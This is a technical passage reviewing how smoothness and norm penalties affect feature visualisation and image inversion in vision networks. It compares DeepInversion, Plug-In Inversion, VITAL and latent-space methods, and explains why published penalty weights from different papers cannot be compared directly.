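The penalties' effects are the easiest to discount when interpreting an image. They can blur, enlarge and flatten, but they can't add an eye or a leaf, and their formulas show in advance which patterns they favour. However, they still allow many unnatural images, and the optimisation often ends at one of them when the target activations come from a deep layer.

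A trained generator has the opposite problem, because it may add details that the studied network doesn't respond to. An eye in its picture may be there because the network responds to eyes, or because faces in photographs have them. Changing the eye and measuring the feature error again would help show which, as with the green areas.

The simple penalties are usually the better choice for studying what is sufficient to produce an activation, because with them every visible object needs some support from the network. They are poor evidence that a layer has lost some property, since the fc8 inversions lacked colour and layout even though the layer still held information about both.

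## Do the penalties still help with later networks and other targets?

Several later methods keep a smoothness penalty and a squared-norm (L2) penalty but rely mainly on a different constraint, which compares the image's activations with those of real photographs. The few experiments that vary the penalties suggest that they help most when there are few other constraints on the image. The penalty weights differ greatly between papers in both definition and size, so a published weight is hard to interpret without its formula.

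### Matching stored statistics

In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepInversion, which generates images for use when the original training data is missing. They generated images of each class from a trained classifier, the teacher, and used them to train a second network, the student. The student's accuracy on real photographs shows how useful the images are, so nobody has to judge them by eye.

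DeepInversion makes use of batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel, and during training it stores running averages of the channel's mean and variance. The stored values therefore describe the activations that real photographs produced. The search minimises

L(x, y) + α_TV · R_TV(x) + α_L2 · R_L2(x) + α_f · R_feature(x)

where L is the classification loss for the chosen class y. The last term compares the generated images with the stored values:

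R_feature = Σ ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + Σ ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖

Here μ_l and σ²_l are the channel means and variances that a batch of generated images produces in layer l, and m_l and v_l are the stored ones. Unlike total variation, this term contains information about the training photographs.

Yin and colleagues added the terms one at a time on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. The table gives the student's percentage accuracy for three teacher-student pairs.

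| Terms in the objective | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | VGG-11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.6 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Plus total variation and L2 | 36.6 | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Plus stored statistics | 84.2 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| Plus a reward for images that the student gets wrong | 90.8 | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| Accuracy of the teacher | 92.3 | 92.3 | 95.4 |

The two penalties add 16 to 26 percentage points, and the stored statistics add another 44 to 61. Each row keeps all the terms above it, so no row has the statistics without the penalties. The statistics alone might remove much of the same noise, in which case the penalties would contribute less than the second row suggests. The L2 penalty seems dispensable, because Yin and colleagues set its weight to zero in some of their experiments on ImageNet, though they always kept total variation.

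Yin and colleagues also generated images from a ResNet-50 and tested whether other networks could classify them. When the images were made with only the penalties, ResNet-50 put every image in the intended class, but ResNet-18 did so for 28.0% of them and VGG-11 for 6.7%. Adding the stored statistics raised these figures to 94.4% and 80.1%. The images made with only the penalties evidently relied on patterns that work for one network but not for others, which a smoothness penalty did not exclude.

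### Do the weights need retuning for each network?

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, object that the best penalty weights "vary wildly depending on architecture and training set". They don't measure the best weights for a range of networks, but their claim fits DeepInversion's settings, which weight the stored statistics at 0.01 for ImageNet and between 1 and 100 for CIFAR-10.

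Their other objection is that stored statistics exist only in networks with batch normalisation. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to exchange information between them, don't use it. Neither do networks such as ResMLP, which mix the patches through ordinary weighted sums.

Plug-In Inversion uses no penalties. Instead, it changes the image's colours at random before each pass through the network:

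ColorShift(x) = σx − μ

For each colour channel, the program draws a contrast factor σ between 0.37 and 2.72 and an offset μ between −1 and 1. It averages the classification loss over up to 32 such versions of the image. It also applies jitter and enlarges the image in seven stages, starting from a small patch.

To test whether ColorShift replaces total variation, Ghiasi and colleagues varied the smoothness weight with and without ColorShift. Without it, small weights gave noisy images and large weights gave blurry ones. With it, the weight made little difference, and the images remained clear even when the weight was zero. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that unnatural colours force the search to find meaningful content. ColorShift may also act like jitter, since a fine pattern that raises the score at only one contrast won't raise it consistently when the contrast varies randomly.

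The test used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, and Ghiasi and colleagues note that such networks are easier to invert. It also covered only a few classes and relied on judgement by eye. It therefore doesn't show that ColorShift makes the smoothness weight irrelevant in ordinary networks. However, the full method did produce recognisable images from dozens of ordinary networks with the same settings and no penalty.

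Ghiasi and colleagues also compared their method with a search that uses only the two penalties. They generated one image per ImageNet class from each of two networks without convolutional stages and had various other networks classify them. The Inception score in the table rises when a classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes.

| Network inverted | Method | Classified as intended | Inception score |
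|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | Penalties | 35.2% | 2.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/32) | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 28.2 |
| ResMLP-36 | Penalties | 51.3% | 3.3 |
| ResMLP-36 | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 6.8 |

The penalties do clearly worse than Plug-In Inversion on the vision transformer, but on ResMLP the average accuracies are about equal. Most networks classified the ResMLP images from Plug-In Inversion more accurately, but a few were much more accurate on the penalised ones. The penalties can therefore still produce images that other networks recognise, even from an architecture very different from AlexNet. Ghiasi and colleagues do not report tuning the penalty weights for these two networks, so unsuitable weights may explain part of the gap on the vision transformer. That would support their complaint about retuning, but it would not show that well-tuned penalties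 fail.

### Matching whole distributions

DeepInversion can also work without the stored means and variances if a small set of real images is available. When Yin and colleagues calculated the means and variances from 100 real images, the student's accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 84.4% using the stored values. *VITAL* compares the full distribution of activations in each channel with the distribution for real images.

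A mean and a variance leave a lot open. The activations 0, 0, 3 and the activations 2, 2, −1 both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, but the first set contains one strong response and the second contains two moderate ones. To match the full distribution, the program follows these steps for every channel of the chosen layers:

1. It sorts the activations that each reference photograph produces, from lowest to highest, and averages the sorted lists.
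2. It ranks the activations of the generated image.
3. It assigns the lowest average as the target for the lowest activation, the next for the second lowest, and so on.
4. It takes the mean squared difference between activations and targets as the loss, and adjusts the pixels to reduce it.

For example, if the generated image produces 2, 9, 4 and the sorted average is 0, 1, 5, the targets are 0, 5, 1 and the loss is (4 + 16 + 9)/3, or about 9.7. The strong activations can occur anywhere in the image, but the loss penalises having too many of them. If photographs of a dog usually show one face, an image full of dog faces has too many strong activations in the channels that respond to faces. Methods that only maximise a class score often produce this repetition.

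The reference set for a class is 50 photographs of that class. For an intermediate unit, it is the image patches that activate the unit most, and the program also multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. Grass behind an animal therefore has little influence on the picture of a unit that responds to ears.

The loss for the standard class images does not include the class score, so the chosen class affects them only through the reference photographs. A recognisable zebra therefore shows that the matched layers retain a lot of information about zebra photographs, but it is weaker evidence of what the zebra unit responds to.

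### What the penalties add to distribution matching

The appendix to *VITAL* shows how images of intermediate units in ResNet-50 change with the weights of its total variation and L2 penalties, but it reports no scores or human ratings for them. These images also lack the transparency map that normally hides regions the optimisation barely changed. Starting noise tends to remain in those regions, so in the finished images the map hides some of the noise that the penalties are meant to remove.

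The paper gives penalty weights only for the intermediate units and for a variant of the class images that uses relevance, where each weight is 0.00001. It gives none for the standard class images that the main comparison is based on, so the results of that comparison can't be credited to the penalties.

Another ablation suggests why the penalties add so little. When the program matched only the early blocks of ResNet-50, the images reproduced mainly colours and textures. Matching deeper blocks brought out shapes but also more high-frequency noise. Early filters respond to edges and fine patterns, so matching their activations determines how much fine detail the image should contain. A smoothness penalty can only reduce detail, regardless of how much a real photograph would contain.

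The main comparison covers five networks trained on ImageNet. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network, and the last two are vision transformers with different patch sizes. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, chose among the 1,000 class names for each generated image. The table shows the percentage of images for which its first choice was right.

| Network | Fourier method | MACO | DeepInversion | *VITAL* | Real photographs |
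|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | – | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 | 65.8 |

DeepInversion already includes total variation and L2 penalties, but it scores less than half as high as distribution matching on ResNet-50, so the difference must come mainly from something other than these penalties. The most likely source is the reference photographs. DeepInversion uses statistics of the whole training set, whereas distribution matching uses photographs of the target class. Adding 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set lowered the score from 66.6% to 47.3%, although ResNet-50 still classified 99.9% of the generated images as intended.

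Images generated from ViT-L-16 also get higher CLIP scores than real photographs, so the CLIP score does not measure realism. On ResNet-50, DeepInversion comes closer to photographs by another measure, which compares the distributions of activations in the network's second-to-last layer. But it needs large batches. When it generates one image at a time, its CLIP score drops from 29.9% to 4.7%, because a single image has to match the statistics of the entire training set.

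The same tests included Plug-In Inversion, which scored 38.5% on ViT-L-32, 11.0% on DenseNet121 and 2.0% on ConvNeXt. Its published code had no batch-size setting for ConvNeXt, so that score may understate how well the method works on that network. Still, avoiding penalty weights does not guarantee images of similar quality from every network.

### The user studies

The main user study for *VITAL* had 58 participants and three tasks:

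- They rated from 1 to 5 how well images of ten classes matched the name of the class.
- They rated how well images for ten intermediate units matched real image patches that strongly activate those units.
- They described nine images in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was to the class name.

Distribution matching received far more ratings of 4 and 5 than the other methods in the first two tasks. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than theirs. Even its weakest results were fairly good, with a similarity near 0.5 at the fifth percentile, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

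The second task favours the method, because its images already imitate the activations of patches like those the participants saw. The third is more convincing, because participants had no class name or photograph to guide them. But for class images, it measures whether people can recognise the class, and the reference photographs supply much of the information they need.

A second study, with 42 people, used the task in which participants predict how covering part of a photograph changes a unit's activation.

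| Method | Correct for class units | Correct for intermediate units |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| *VITAL* | 100% | 95.2% |

The percentages for class units are consistent with each person giving one answer per method, so MACO's score would mean three wrong answers out of 42. The percentages for intermediate units are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would make the lead over MACO eight answers. The study reports no scores for people who saw no examples, so it's unclear how much any of the images helped. Neither study varied the penalties.

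### Features of sparse autoencoders

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers now visualise combinations of units instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent a layer's activations using a set of features, only a few of which are strongly active for any one image.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained an autoencoder on the 512 activations of the last pooling layer in a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten classes. The autoencoder is linear, so each feature's activation is a weighted sum of those 512 activations. Activation maximisation can target a feature if the vector Φ0 contains the feature's weights instead of a one for a single unit and zeros for the rest. The input is still an image, so the same penalties on pixels can apply unchanged.

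Flovik shows an image being optimised for a "golf ball" feature. It starts as noise, forms circular shapes and ends with the dimpled texture of golf balls. The paper's stronger evidence comes from editing the network. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other nine classes. This tests the feature's role without an optimised image, so the penalties can't affect the result.

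### Total variation on a latent

A latent diffusion model gradually removes noise from a latent, a compressed grid of numbers, which a decoder then turns into an image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, visualise features of one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, by optimising the latent instead of the pixels. Optimising pixels was about ten times slower in their tests, and they note that passing derivatives through the extra convolutions adds checkerboard patterns.

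Their smoothness penalty is

R_TV(z) = (1/HW) Σ ( |z_{i+1,j} − z_{i,j}| + |z_{i,j+1} − z_{i,j}| )

where z is the latent and H and W are its height and width. This corresponds to an exponent of one, applied separately to vertical and horizontal differences. It makes sense only if neighbouring positions in the latent represent neighbouring parts of the image. If the encoder scrambled the positions, a difference between neighbours would reveal nothing about smoothness. Szokalski and Modrzejewski argue that modern encoders preserve much of the image's two-dimensional layout.

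A total variation penalty on a latent is not equivalent to one on pixels, even though both have a spatial layout. The numbers in a latent are not brightness values, so equal differences between them may not look equally large in the picture. Each position in a Stable Diffusion latent also stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so the penalty cannot directly control fine patterns within a block, which the decoder produces.

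The alpha-norm has a counterpart here too. Latent values normally lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder turns values outside this range into oversaturated colours. Szokalski and Modrzejewski penalise the square of any excess beyond the range. Like the alpha-norm's sixth power, this mainly affects extreme values, but the penalty is zero inside the range.

They tested smoothness weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5 on six ordinary channels and six features of a sparse autoencoder, all from the same layer, and chose the best pictures by eye.

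| Best smoothness weight | Ordinary channels | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| No clear winner | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |

For ordinary channels, a total variation weight of 0.5 usually removed noise and kept the structure, but in one case it also removed a feather-like texture. For most autoencoder features, even 0.5 began to wash out the image, and higher weights left it almost uniform. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore use 0.5 for channels and no total variation penalty for autoencoder features.

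In this test, the program also filtered high frequencies out of the derivative, and each search started from an image that the diffusion model had generated with the target feature artificially strengthened. In an earlier test, searches that started from noise had all ended in noise. The results therefore show only what total variation adds to the filtering and the choice of starting image.

The difference between channels and autoencoder features may be partly due to scale. If a feature's activation has a smaller derivative than a channel's, the same weight of 0.5 smooths the feature's picture more. In that case, weights between 0 and 0.5, which the test did not include, might have helped.

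### Why published weights cannot be compared

The term "total variation" covers several formulas in these papers. Yin and colleagues shift the image by one pixel in four directions, subtract the original, and add up the norms of the four differences. For a single shift, the penalty is

( Σ (x_shifted − x)² )^(1/2)

The formula takes the square root of the sum over the whole image, while total variation proper takes it at each pixel before summing. The formula therefore has no exact counterpart among the exponents β in Mahendran and Vedaldi's version. Doubling the contrast doubles the penalty, as with β = 1. But spreading a vertical edge over 16 pixels divides the penalty by four, so the formula blurs edges, as β = 2 does.

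The penalty's strength also changes during the search. Its derivative is the derivative of the sum of squared differences, divided by twice the norm, so the same weight has a larger effect once the image is smooth. If the typical difference between neighbours falls from 1.4 in the starting noise to 0.2, the penalty acts like a quadratic one whose weight has grown sevenfold.

| Work | Smoothness penalty | Weight |
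|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015 | Squared differences, summed (β = 2) | 0.5 to 50 |
| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet images | Norm over the whole image | 0.0001 |
| Yin and colleagues, adding classes to a network | Norm over the whole image, plus absolute differences | 0.00003 to 0.00006, plus 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Ghiasi and colleagues, demonstrations on the robust network | Norm over the whole image | 0.0005 |
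| *VITAL*, intermediate units | Exponent not stated | 0.000003 |
| Szokalski and Modrzejewski | Absolute differences in the latent, averaged | 0 or 0.5 |

In the third row, the weight on the absolute differences is more than 3,000 times the weight on their norm, although Yin and colleagues chose the weights to make all terms similar in size. If their program summed the absolute differences, that term would be at least as large as the norm and would need the smaller weight. The program presumably averages them instead, which makes the term much smaller.

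The table shows how much the penalty can differ under four definitions, calculated for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels in which every pixel differs from its right and lower neighbours by a tenth of the full brightness range. The calculations ignore the borders and use only horizontal and vertical differences.

| Definition | Brightness from 0 to 1 | Brightness from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
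| Squared differences, summed | 1,004 | 65 million |
| Total variation proper, summed | 7,096 | 1.8 million |
| Norm over the whole image | 45 | 11,400 |
| Absolute differences, averaged | 0.2 | 51 |

With a weight of 0.01, the same image could thus add anything from 0.002 to about 650,000 to the objective. The size of the other terms also matters. Mahendran and Vedaldi's normalised inversion loss is about 1 for a blank image, while the usual classification loss is about 7 when a network assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes. Anyone who reuses a published weight therefore needs to know the exponent, the pixel scale, whether the program sums or averages, and the size of the fidelity loss.
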